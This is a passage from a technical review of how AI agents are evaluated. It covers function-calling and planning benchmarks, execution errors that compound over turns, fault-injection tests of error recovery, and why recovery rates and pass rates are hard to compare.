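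A 20% disagreement rate for one model makes small differences between models hard to interpret. It also means that testing tool use in isolation doesn't avoid the grading problems that affect whole-task benchmarks. The rate doesn't mean that every model's score is off by 20 points, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out.

### What the current version adds

BFCL has changed a great deal under the same name. According to the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page from Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, the first version tested single and parallel calls. The second added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, and the third added tasks with several turns. The current version, V4, adds tests of web search, memory and how much a model's performance depends on the notation for tools and calls.

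EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 22 types of task and gives the formula for the overall score. Web search and memory together count for 40%, multi-turn tasks for 30%, and the two groups of single-turn calls for 10% each. The last 10% is for "hallucination", which covers calls that the model should not have made. Format sensitivity does not count toward the score.

The same page includes a sample run of a model called qwen-plus. It scored 85% on both groups of single-turn calls and 95% on hallucination, but 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and about 36% on search and memory, which brought its overall score down to 52%. The run used ten tasks of each type, too few to judge qwen-plus by, but it shows how much the overall score now depends on tasks with many steps. These tasks make up 70% of a V4 score, so it no longer isolates whether a model can write a correct call. Readers who want to know that need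 the separate category scores.

### Grading the plan alone

The most direct way to test planning is to ask for a plan and grade it before anyone carries it out. PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) does this with classical planning puzzles. In a Blocksworld puzzle, for example, block C might sit on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is to put A on B. A valid plan moves C to the table, then picks up A and places it on B. A plan that starts by picking up A is invalid because C is on top of it. A program can simulate each step, so it can accept any plan that works, including one nobody had thought of.

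Early results were poor, and many researchers concluded that language models could not plan. That changed quickly, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a well-established planning program. The models produced valid plans for puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and some of these plans ran to 1,194 steps.

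Some models now score close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested four PlanBench puzzle sets, two of them disguised so that models can't recognise the familiar version. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% without any help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but reached 100% on three of the sets with a pipeline built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6% with the same pipeline. PlanBench appears to test only planning, but its scores also depend on the software around the model, at least for models not already near the top.

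TravelPlanner (Xie et al., 2024) uses a more everyday task, in which the model plans a trip of several days that fits a budget and other requirements. In one version, the model must first use tools to find flights, hotels and restaurants. In another, it receives all this information at the start, so only this version tests planning by itself. The original paper reported that GPT-4 agents satisfied every requirement on 0.6% of requests. People still cite this figure in arguments about whether models can plan, but GPT-4 is several generations old, and the result doesn't show how well current models plan.

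Newer tests take the same approach. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), for example, was built specifically to diagnose how agents plan. But all such tests are limited because they evaluate a plan against a world the model knows in advance, while an agent often learns what it needs to know only after it has started.

### Supplying the plan and testing the execution

The opposite approach is to give the model the plan and see whether it can follow the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Their test requires neither planning nor outside knowledge.

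The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If `river` is 40 and `stone` is −15, a model that gets `river` in the first turn and `stone` in the second should answer 40 and then 25. The model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge it needs (their values), so any mistake is in execution.

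In the main experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

A simple calculation shows why this is surprising. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

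t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the longest feasible task is about 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it is about 693, so improving accuracy on each step by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. The "illusion" in the title is that progress may look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can manage is growing fast.

But Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its accuracy per turn must have averaged about 95% or lower. Since it had started out nearly perfect, its accuracy must have dropped as the turns went on.

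#### Errors that breed errors

Either the growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes might have caused this decline. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, which is an effect of length. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. The measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous answer, even when that answer was wrong, so this second effect isn't just old errors carrying over into new totals. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue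 a text full of errors with more errors.

Larger models such as Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as errors in the history increased. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped only a little. Removing older turns from the context worked better, but this is possible only when the model doesn't need them. In this task, the model needs only the latest total.

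Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers in their history were entirely wrong or correct, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them, but this experiment tested only one family of thinking models.

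Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models are all from 2025, and the numbers are most useful for showing how much models can differ on a task whose individual steps are trivial.

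#### What the adding test can explain

The experiment was partly a reply to Shojaee and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" because they break down when puzzles become long enough. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models in that study must have had a correct plan, since they followed one for many steps before failing. The adding test partly supports them by showing that a model can fail a long task that requires no planning, but it can't prove that the models failed at execution in those particular puzzles.

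It is also uncertain how far the results apply to agents. Unlike the adding test, real tasks offer many possible actions, often several good plans, and a chance to correct mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop trial, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates rest on a subjective reading of each case, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons, such as failing to find a better approach. The estimates are a reason to look for the effect in agents, but they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

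### Taking the planning aid away

Some harnesses make the model write a plan before it acts. Evaluators can run the same model with and without this step and compare the results. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, compared four versions of an agent on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and 200 from ToolSandbox, a benchmark with a simulated user and tools that depend on each other's effects. Besides the usual success rate, they recorded how often an agent got through a whole trial without a single invalid call, such as one that uses a record number it has not yet looked up. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

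| Version | BFCL: success | BFCL: no invalid call | ToolSandbox: success | ToolSandbox: no invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Writes a plan, need not follow it | 78% | 78% | 61% | 82% |
| Acts on the plan | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
| Acts on the plan after a check | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

Removing the unchecked plan lowered the agent's success on BFCL by 33 points. With the plan, however, the agent made at least one invalid call in more than half of its trials. The success score doesn't reflect these errors when the agent recovers from them. For example, the agent might follow the plan and try to delete a contact before looking up the contact's identifier. The tool rejects the call, the agent finds the identifier and tries again, and the final result is correct.

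The benefit also depended on the task. On ToolSandbox it was only 10 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two success rates overlap. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, the version with the highest success rate differed between models, and with Llama-4 Maverick three of the four versions tied at 18%. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made at the start goes out of date when the customer says something new. This explanation seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

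The comparison measures how much a particular planning step helps a particular model, not how well the model plans. A model may gain nothing from writing a plan first, either because it already plans well in its own reasoning or because its plans are useless. The extra step also gives the model more computation, which could help by itself. The method gets harder to use as planning moves from outside software into the trained model, a shift that Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Pipelines*. An evaluator can remove an outside planner but not the planning that a model does as part of its reasoning.

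### T-Eval and scoring the parts one by one

T-Eval, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to score many of these skills in one benchmark. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) reports that it has 23,305 test cases, with an average of 5.8 calls per request. Its six separate scores roughly cover producing a call in the required format (instruct), laying out the steps (plan), working out what to do next (reason), choosing a tool (retrieve), filling in the tool's arguments (understand) and judging the result (review). *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) still reports T-Eval results, alongside BFCL's multi-turn tasks and τ²-bench.

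The attraction is obvious, since a developer whose model is good at everything except arguments knows what to work on. But the scores don't isolate the skills as neatly as their labels suggest. T-Eval asks for answers in two formats, plain text and JSON, a structured notation that programs can read easily. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports the results separately:

| Model | Plan, text | Plan, JSON | Retrieve, text | Retrieve, JSON |
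|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 65.2 | 48.3 | 88.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 65.1 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.0 | 64.0 | 93.6 | 62.5 |

In plain text, the two 3B models are equally good at planning, but in JSON the one trained for programming is 33 points ahead. The format is unlikely to change its planning ability that much, so the JSON score probably also measures how well a model writes JSON. *Synthesize and Reward* reports an average of the two formats, which hides the difference. These are small, older models, and stronger ones have less trouble with formats, but the table suggests that a sub-skill score can partly measure something other than the skill it is named after.

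### What isolated scores leave out

Isolated tests are designed to remove complications, including some that make real work hard. A single-call test has a short prompt and a fixed situation, but an agent halfway through a long task has to find the relevant value among pages of earlier output, and the right call may have changed since the last one. For example, a call that was correct before the agent cancelled a booking may be wrong afterwards.

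BFCL's single-turn scores also don't reflect how much harm an error would do. A wrong interest rate in a harmless calculation loses as much credit as a wrong amount in a bank transfer would. Rezaeian and colleagues point out that when calls move money, use up resources or change permanent records, it matters how early an agent goes wrong and whether it can undo the damage. Their own measure also misses some errors. It would count the call with an interest rate of 4 as valid, because the tool accepts the call and runs it.

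A model may also do well on each skill separately but worse when a task combines them. Sinha and colleagues split their adding task into its two operations, looking up a number and adding two numbers, and tested each alone. The models were almost perfect at both, even over long conversations. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and worse again when they also had to look the numbers up. Testing only lookup and addition would have led an evaluator to predict near-perfect results on the whole task.

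### Do isolated scores predict success on whole tasks?

*Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score close to the maximum on BFCL's basic single-turn category and still fail the multi-turn ones. This is partly because a longer task gives the model more chances to make an error. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of its calls right has only about a 55% chance of making 30 correct calls in a row.

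An agent can also score low on the parts and still succeed at the whole task. In one of the BFCL comparisons by Rezaeian and colleagues, Llama-4 Maverick with an unchecked plan got through only 10 of 200 trials without an invalid call. It still completed 148 tasks, 138 of them after at least one invalid call, because it could recover from failed calls. A single-turn test can't measure that recovery.

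Isolated scores are most safely used for diagnosis. If an agent keeps failing a task that involves dates and the model also gets dates wrong in isolation, a developer has a good idea of what to fix. Using isolated scores to predict success on new tasks requires much more evidence. Evaluators would have to compare isolated and whole-task scores across many models, ideally using many tests. They would also have to show that isolated scores improve predictions beyond what they could already infer from newer models tending to be better at everything.

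### Two scores called "planning"

Comparing planning scores across benchmarks is riskier than comparing tool-use scores, because the benchmarks often test different things. *ToolEyes* (2024) scores "behavior planning" as one of five abilities needed for tool use. *Skill2Env* (2026), which generates tasks for training agents, makes planning harder by making later operations depend on earlier results and by limiting the total resources an agent may use. The *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2025) groups PlanBench under "planning and multi-step reasoning" with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles.

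| Test | What the model has to do | What it knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | List actions that lead from a starting position to a goal | Everything |
| TravelPlanner | Choose flights, hotels and meals that fit a set of requirements | Everything, or only the request |
| T-Eval, "plan" | List the tool calls that a request needs | The request and the tools |
| *Skill2Env* | Complete a whole task with dependencies and limits | Only part of the situation |
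| GSM8K | Solve a word problem in several steps | Everything |

A model could do well on one of these and badly on another because they require different skills. Solving Blocksworld requires tracking positions exactly over hundreds of moves, but not judging what the user would like. Planning a trip requires weighing several requirements at once, though the order of the bookings hardly matters. In the *Skill2Env* tasks, a good plan may have to include finding out what the problem is, and the score also depends on carrying out the plan.

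Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order. This definition fits PlanBench and T-Eval quite well, but it fits TravelPlanner only loosely, since most of the difficulty there is in choosing between options. When two benchmarks rank models differently on planning, the first thing to check is therefore what each benchmark's tasks required, since a difference in tasks may explain the result without either score being wrong.

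## Measuring error recovery

In the checkout example, the agent typed `pytest`, got "command not found", and ran the same tests with a different command. The model had to notice that the command had failed, work out that the shell couldn't find the program, choose another command, and read the new output to check that the tests had run. An agent can go wrong at any of these stages. If it misses the error, it carries on as though the tests had passed. If it misdiagnoses the error, it may spend ten steps repairing tests that were never broken. It may also type `pytest` over and over, or finish without checking that its fix worked.

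Testers mostly score the response, because a program can see the agent's next tool call but not the diagnosis behind it. The right response depends on the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A service is briefly overloaded | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | An edit fails because the call left the text to replace empty | Call again with the corrected value |
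| Unrecoverable | A service demands an access token that the agent doesn't have | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command ends with an error code | Depends on the situation |

The failed `pytest` command is ambiguous. Another command happened to work, but on a different computer the agent might have had to install `pytest` or ask the user.

An agent should repeat a call after a transient error only when repeating it is safe. If a payment tool times out, the charge may have gone through before the connection dropped, and a second call could charge the customer twice. The agent should look up the payment before trying again.

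### Making tools fail on purpose

An evaluator who waits for errors to happen gets different errors from every agent. Fault injection avoids this by causing the same error each time:

1. The tester puts a program between the agent and its tools.
2. For each task, the tester chooses a tool that will fail. The fault can be open (an error message) or silent (normal-looking data that is wrong), and it can affect one call or every call.
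3. The agent starts the task. When it calls the chosen tool, the program returns the prepared response.
4. If the agent tries again, a transient fault has gone and a permanent one is still there.
5. The grader scores the agent's recovery from the fault and, separately, its success on the whole task.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the ToolMaze benchmark this way in *When Tools Fail*. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, and each task comes in a fault-free version and four faulty ones. An open transient fault might return "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and an open permanent one "Tool Permanently Removed". A silent fault might return Tokyo's weather for a question about Beijing, or give a count of ten items above a list of two. Where several tools can do the same job, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

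ToolMaze defines the recovery rate as

recovery rate = trials in which the agent met the fault and recovered / trials in which it met the fault

Recovering means retrying after a transient fault, finding another route around a permanent one, or stopping when no route exists. These are the averages for nine models, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

| | Open fault | Silent fault |
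|---|---|---|
| One call only | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

In the top row, calling the tool again fixes both faults, so the gap of more than 50 points must come largely from models failing to detect that the data was wrong.

The figures for permanent faults combine two different responses, switching to a substitute tool and stopping when there is none. Without the warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 68% of tasks with an open permanent fault when a simple substitute for the broken tool existed. It succeeded on only 5% when there was no substitute and it should have stopped. The warning raised these figures to 75% and 39%. The low scores for stopping may partly reflect strict grading, since an agent that calls a later tool in the chain gets no credit.

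The warning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 too, raising its success rate with open transient faults from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost the 77.0% it achieved with no faults. The model was evidently able to retry, and a few sentences in the prompt were enough to make it do so.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that recovery improves more slowly than ordinary task success as models grow. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in fault-free success but only 5 in recovery. Six models from several companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the recovery average includes silent faults, on which most of the models score close to zero. Still, the result suggests that a larger model won't necessarily be good at recovery.

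#### Skill and luck

Many testers inject faults at random, so the score depends partly on luck. An agent that always retries looks skilful if the fault happens to clear on the next call, and an agent that sensibly retried once looks bad if the fault persists.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance what each trial requires. In some trials the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In others it blocks that tool throughout, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In a third group it blocks every useful route. It adds these conditions to existing customer-service and BFCL tasks. Calls to unblocked tools still fail at random, with six types of open fault and three of silent fault, but no tool fails at random more than twice in a row.

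They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks without adding any substitute tools. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 points. The size of the drop depends on how often the tester makes tools fail, so a reported drop means little without the fault rate. The small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed about 64% of one set of retail tasks when nothing failed, 53.2% with faults on 5% of calls, and 21.6% with faults on 40% of calls, the default.

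Silent faults hurt this model's performance less than open ones did, the reverse of the pattern in ToolMaze. The model passed 33.8% of trials with false facts in the tool's output, but only 6.2% of those with server errors. This is probably because the two benchmarks score different things. In Chen and colleagues' setup, a silent fault changes what the agent sees but doesn't block its action, as an open fault does. An agent that misses a false detail about a product can still cancel the right order and pass, because the grader checks the final records. ToolMaze gives credit for recovery only if the agent does something about the bad data.

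Chen and colleagues could not score the trials in which every route was blocked, because the original graders give no credit for stopping. An agent that correctly tells the customer it can't help gets the same zero as one that retries until it runs out of steps.

#### Real software and bad advice

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects faults around a private installation of GitLab, a real application where programmers store code and track problems, called issues. The agent must read some files, check the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplies the wording of the issue and the report, so the benchmark tests how the agent carries out the work. Faults include a rate limit that lasts one or five seconds, a forged confirmation of a check that never ran, a burst of server errors, and the loss of permission halfway through the task.

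One score covers only the final state of the files and issues, while the other also requires the agent to have read the files, verified the result and ended with a message in a set format. Of 1,879 trials with known outcomes, 318 reached the right state but did not meet all the other requirements. In all 318 the final message was missing or invalid, and in 311 the agent had also skipped required reading.

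The main experiment tested whether advice helps. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the harness could send it one of two messages. The neutral message invited it to take another turn, while the other listed the unfinished steps and gave advice. Compared with the neutral message, advice lowered full success by 8.33 points for GPT-4o mini. Full success did not change for GPT-4.1 mini and rose by 1.06 points for GPT-4.1, but both of these results are inconclusive because some outcomes are missing.

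In 20 pairs of trials, all involving a rate limit, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message and failed with advice. A rate limit of a few seconds is a transient error, but in the trials with advice the model made no further tool calls and reported the task incomplete. The advice ended with an instruction to "report incomplete" if any step remained blocked. Gupta can't prove that this instruction was the cause, but it would explain why the model gave up instead of waiting.

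In a separate experiment, advice also lowered the score of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, by 7.91 points, and all the losses occurred during bursts of server errors. Gupta later tested revised advice that included which actions had actually gone through. With it, GPT-4o mini reached the correct state in 82 of 96 trials, up from 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, so they could not improve. These tasks are now too easy to show which of the two recovers better.

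### The same error in a different place

Advice changes the information available to the model. Woo and colleagues studied what happens when the information stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

Woo and colleagues wrote 60 short scenarios about tasks such as looking up flights, parcels and restaurant menus. Each scenario has three cases, in which the model's first tool call fails with a transient, fixable or unrecoverable error. In the usual arrangement, the error message comes back as the tool's result. In the alternative, the software removes the failed call and its result, and adds a note to the user's request with the tool's name, the arguments and the error message. They also tested both arrangements with an added sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." That makes four versions of each of the 180 cases, or 720 conversations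 per model.

They ran the models in software that always produces the same output from the same input, so any change in the next action had to come from the arrangement. The table gives the share of correct next actions for five of the eight models in this study, without guidance:

| Model | Transient: tool result | Transient: note | Fixable: tool result | Fixable: note | Unrecoverable: tool result | Unrecoverable: note |
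|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 2% | 95% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 95% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 92% | 23% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a transient error when the error appeared in the tool result, but always did when the same error appeared in a note. An evaluator who had tested only the first case would have concluded that the model didn't know when to retry.

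The table also shows why a test needs more than one kind of error. In the usual arrangement, Qwen3-8B correctly stopped after every unrecoverable error, but it also stopped after nearly every other error. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again whatever the error. Either model would score very well on a test that included only errors for which its response was correct.

Guidance in the tool result helped some models a lot and others very little. Qwen3.5-9B went from 30% to 97% on transient errors, while Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 8%. Scores with guidance measure a narrower skill, because the guidance states the right response and the model doesn't have to work it out.

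However, the note both moved the error and removed the failed call from the history. A second study separated these changes, using new scenarios and identical notes with guidance. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the usual arrangement, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. When the software kept the failed call and put the note after it in a new user message, the model stopped after 100%. In a follow-up to the first study, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again." never made Llama-3.1-8B stop in 60 attempts, while a new user message after the failed call worked in 59.

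Woo and colleagues then built the better arrangement, with guidance, into the software that runs the model, and tested it on ToolMaze. On open faults, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On transient faults alone, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%. There was no measurable gain on a second benchmark of 24 longer tasks, perhaps because correcting one step seldom changes the final state of a long task.

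#### How much of recovery belongs to the harness

The harness usually determines where an error message goes, whether it comes with advice, and whether the failed call stays in the history. A recovery rate therefore partly measures the harness. The same model can score 0% or 100% on the same errors under different harnesses, so "this model recovers from 30% of transient errors" is incomplete without a description of the harness.

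Other results support this. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking a summary of alternative tools, recovery rules and past success rates, and its pass rate under injected faults rose by 16.8 points without retraining. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of recovery and added software that looked up a similar past failure whenever an error occurred. Without the lookup, the recovery rate of their 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 89.7% to 61.4%. The tools were simulated and a model did the grading, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

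Woo and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may be much less sensitive to where an error appears. The harness still affects them, though, since GPT-6.1 Sol did worse when it was given bad advice.

Some harnesses also retry failed calls automatically, so the model receives only the successful result. This makes the agent more dependable for the user, but ToolMaze would fail the agent on transient faults because, as Woo and colleagues note, its grader requires the model itself to call the failed tool again.

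### Errors that nobody planted

Injected faults are tool failures, but agents also make many errors of their own. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied errors that arose during ordinary attempts at computer and web tasks. In one trajectory, an agent searching for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. No tool reported an error, because the click and the typing had both worked. The agent realised its mistake two steps after the wrong click and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

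Finding such errors takes judgement. Two language models independently marked when each error began, when the agent recognised it and when the agent repaired it. Three researchers then checked every annotation. They counted an error as repaired only if the trajectory showed that the obstacle was gone, so an apology from the agent wasn't enough.

The 1,259 trajectories contained 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on OSWorld tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, though the models and harnesses also differed between the two groups. The median repair took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web, but one took 78. In 172 cases the agent repaired the error without showing any sign of having recognised it, so noticing and diagnosing are not always visible in a trajectory. For example, an agent might flip back and forth between two product pages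 and then choose the right product.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. This fits the obvious explanation that one remaining error is often enough to make a task fail. But it doesn't prove that the repairs caused the successes, since errors may be easier to repair in tasks that are also easier to finish.

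Duan and colleagues also found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from the first repair. Another possibility is that some types of error are easy to repair every time.

### Why recovery rates are hard to compare

Suppose two agents each work for 1,000 steps. Agent A makes 10 errors and repairs 5, while agent B makes 100 and repairs 80. B has the higher recovery rate, 80% against 50%, but it leaves 20 errors unrepaired and A leaves only 5, so most users would prefer A. The recovery rate doesn't reflect this because it divides by the number of errors, which itself depends on how well the agent works.

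Duan and colleagues' figures for OSWorld contain a milder case:

| Model | Trajectories | Errors | Repaired | Recovery rate | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 117 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 106 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher recovery rate than Kimi K2.5, but it also left 11 more errors unrepaired, in slightly fewer trajectories. That difference is small and could be due to chance, but the table shows that the two measures can rank the same models differently.

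A model's recovery rate can fall because the model has improved. If a model makes eight typing errors and repairs them all, and makes four wrong diagnoses and repairs one, its recovery rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%. If the next version makes no typing errors but is otherwise unchanged, its rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%.

Researchers also count errors differently. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts at the same problem as one error, so an agent that calls a broken tool four times before switching to another has repaired its only error. A tester who counts every failed call would record four failures and one recovery. Vuddanti and colleagues divide by the number of failures encountered, while ToolMaze divides by the number of trials in which the agent met the fault. Percentages from the three studies aren't comparable, even though all three are called recovery.

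Injected faults remove much of this problem, because the tester decides the number and kind of errors, but an agent still has to reach the faulty tool before it can recover. On ToolMaze's open transient faults, without the warning, the recovery rate was 78.0% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 67.2% for GLM-5.1. Yet GLM-5.1 completed 60.0% of those tasks and the Qwen model only 42.3%. The Qwen model was much weaker on the same tasks without faults, so it probably went wrong more often before reaching the fault, and those trials don't count towards its recovery rate. It's safer to report recovery alongside task success and the number of trials that reached the fault.

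Injecting faults also can't show how often they happen in practice, as Gupta points out. ToolMaze gives silent permanent faults the same weight as brief outages. A company whose tools often time out but rarely return false data would learn more from the separate results for each type of fault than from the average.

The largest omission is the agent's own mistakes. A broken tool often returns an error message, but a wrong edit or a misread instruction usually doesn't produce one. Testers could plant these mistakes too, much as Sinha and colleagues wrote wrong answers into a model's history in their adding test. For a coding agent, testers could start a trial halfway through, with a faulty edit already in the files and in the agent's record of its work, and see whether the agent finds the fault before it finishes.

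## How sub-skills combine into one pass rate

An agent that makes few errors on a long task can have the same pass rate as one that makes more errors but repairs most of them. A short formula shows how much agents with the same pass rate can differ in avoiding and repairing errors.

### A formula for errors and repairs

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent has to get all of them right. It gets each step right at the first try with probability p. When it makes an error, it repairs the error with probability r before moving on. Each step therefore turns out well with probability p + (1 − p)r, and the chance of completing the whole task is

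task success = (p + (1 − p)r)^n

If the agent never repairs anything, r is 0 and the formula becomes p^n. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete.

Here are two invented models on a task of 50 steps:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a step right at the first try (p) | 98% | 96% |
| Repairs an error (r) | 50% | 75% |
| Step turns out well | 99% | 99% |
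| **Completes the task** | **60.5%** | **60.5%** |
| Completes it in a harness where r is 90% for both | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| Completes it in a harness where r is 0 for both | 36.4% | 13.0% |

Model B makes twice as many errors as model A but repairs a larger share of them, so 1% of steps stay wrong for both. Many other combinations of p and r give the same score, so the score alone isn't enough to work out either one. For example, a model that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs an error completes 60.5% of tasks, and so does a model that gets 90% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors.

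The last two rows show what happens when only the harness changes. Suppose a new harness returns clearer error messages, and both models repair 90% of their errors. Model A gains 30 points and model B gains 21, so the two models, which had tied, are now almost nine points apart. In a harness that hides all error messages, the gap is 23 points. This is a model-harness interaction, and it arises even though p stays the same.

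Fault injection can supply an estimate of r, but only for broken tools.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that steps are independent, equally hard and equally necessary. Real tasks break all three assumptions, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 jobs in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each job also exists as a task of its own, so they could multiply the separate pass rates and compare the product with the real result. For chains of two jobs, both figures were about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models actually passed 74.4%. (This comparison leaves out two groups of chains in which many tasks defeated every model. With all chains included, the models passed 60.9%.)

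Part of the difference arises because the grader checks only the last job and the earlier jobs that matter for it, so an agent can skip some of the 20. Successful attempts at the longest chains took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per job. Wan and colleagues also suggest that successes cluster, because a model that handles the early jobs in one simulated service tends to handle the later ones too. They didn't measure how much each explanation contributes.

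Other evidence points the opposite way. One error can lead to others, as the adding test showed, and steps can get harder merely because the task is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists of numbers, and asked it to alternate between multiplying by the next number in one list and adding the next number in the other. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one.

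A further experiment on new problems traced most of this drop to the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop of 31.5 points when the length went from 48 steps to 96. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents. But an evaluator who measures p on short tasks shouldn't assume it stays the same on long ones.

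### Failure per minute of human work

Steps are hard to count in real tasks, so researchers often measure how long a skilled person would take instead. If a task that takes twice as long has twice as many steps, the formula becomes the model Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

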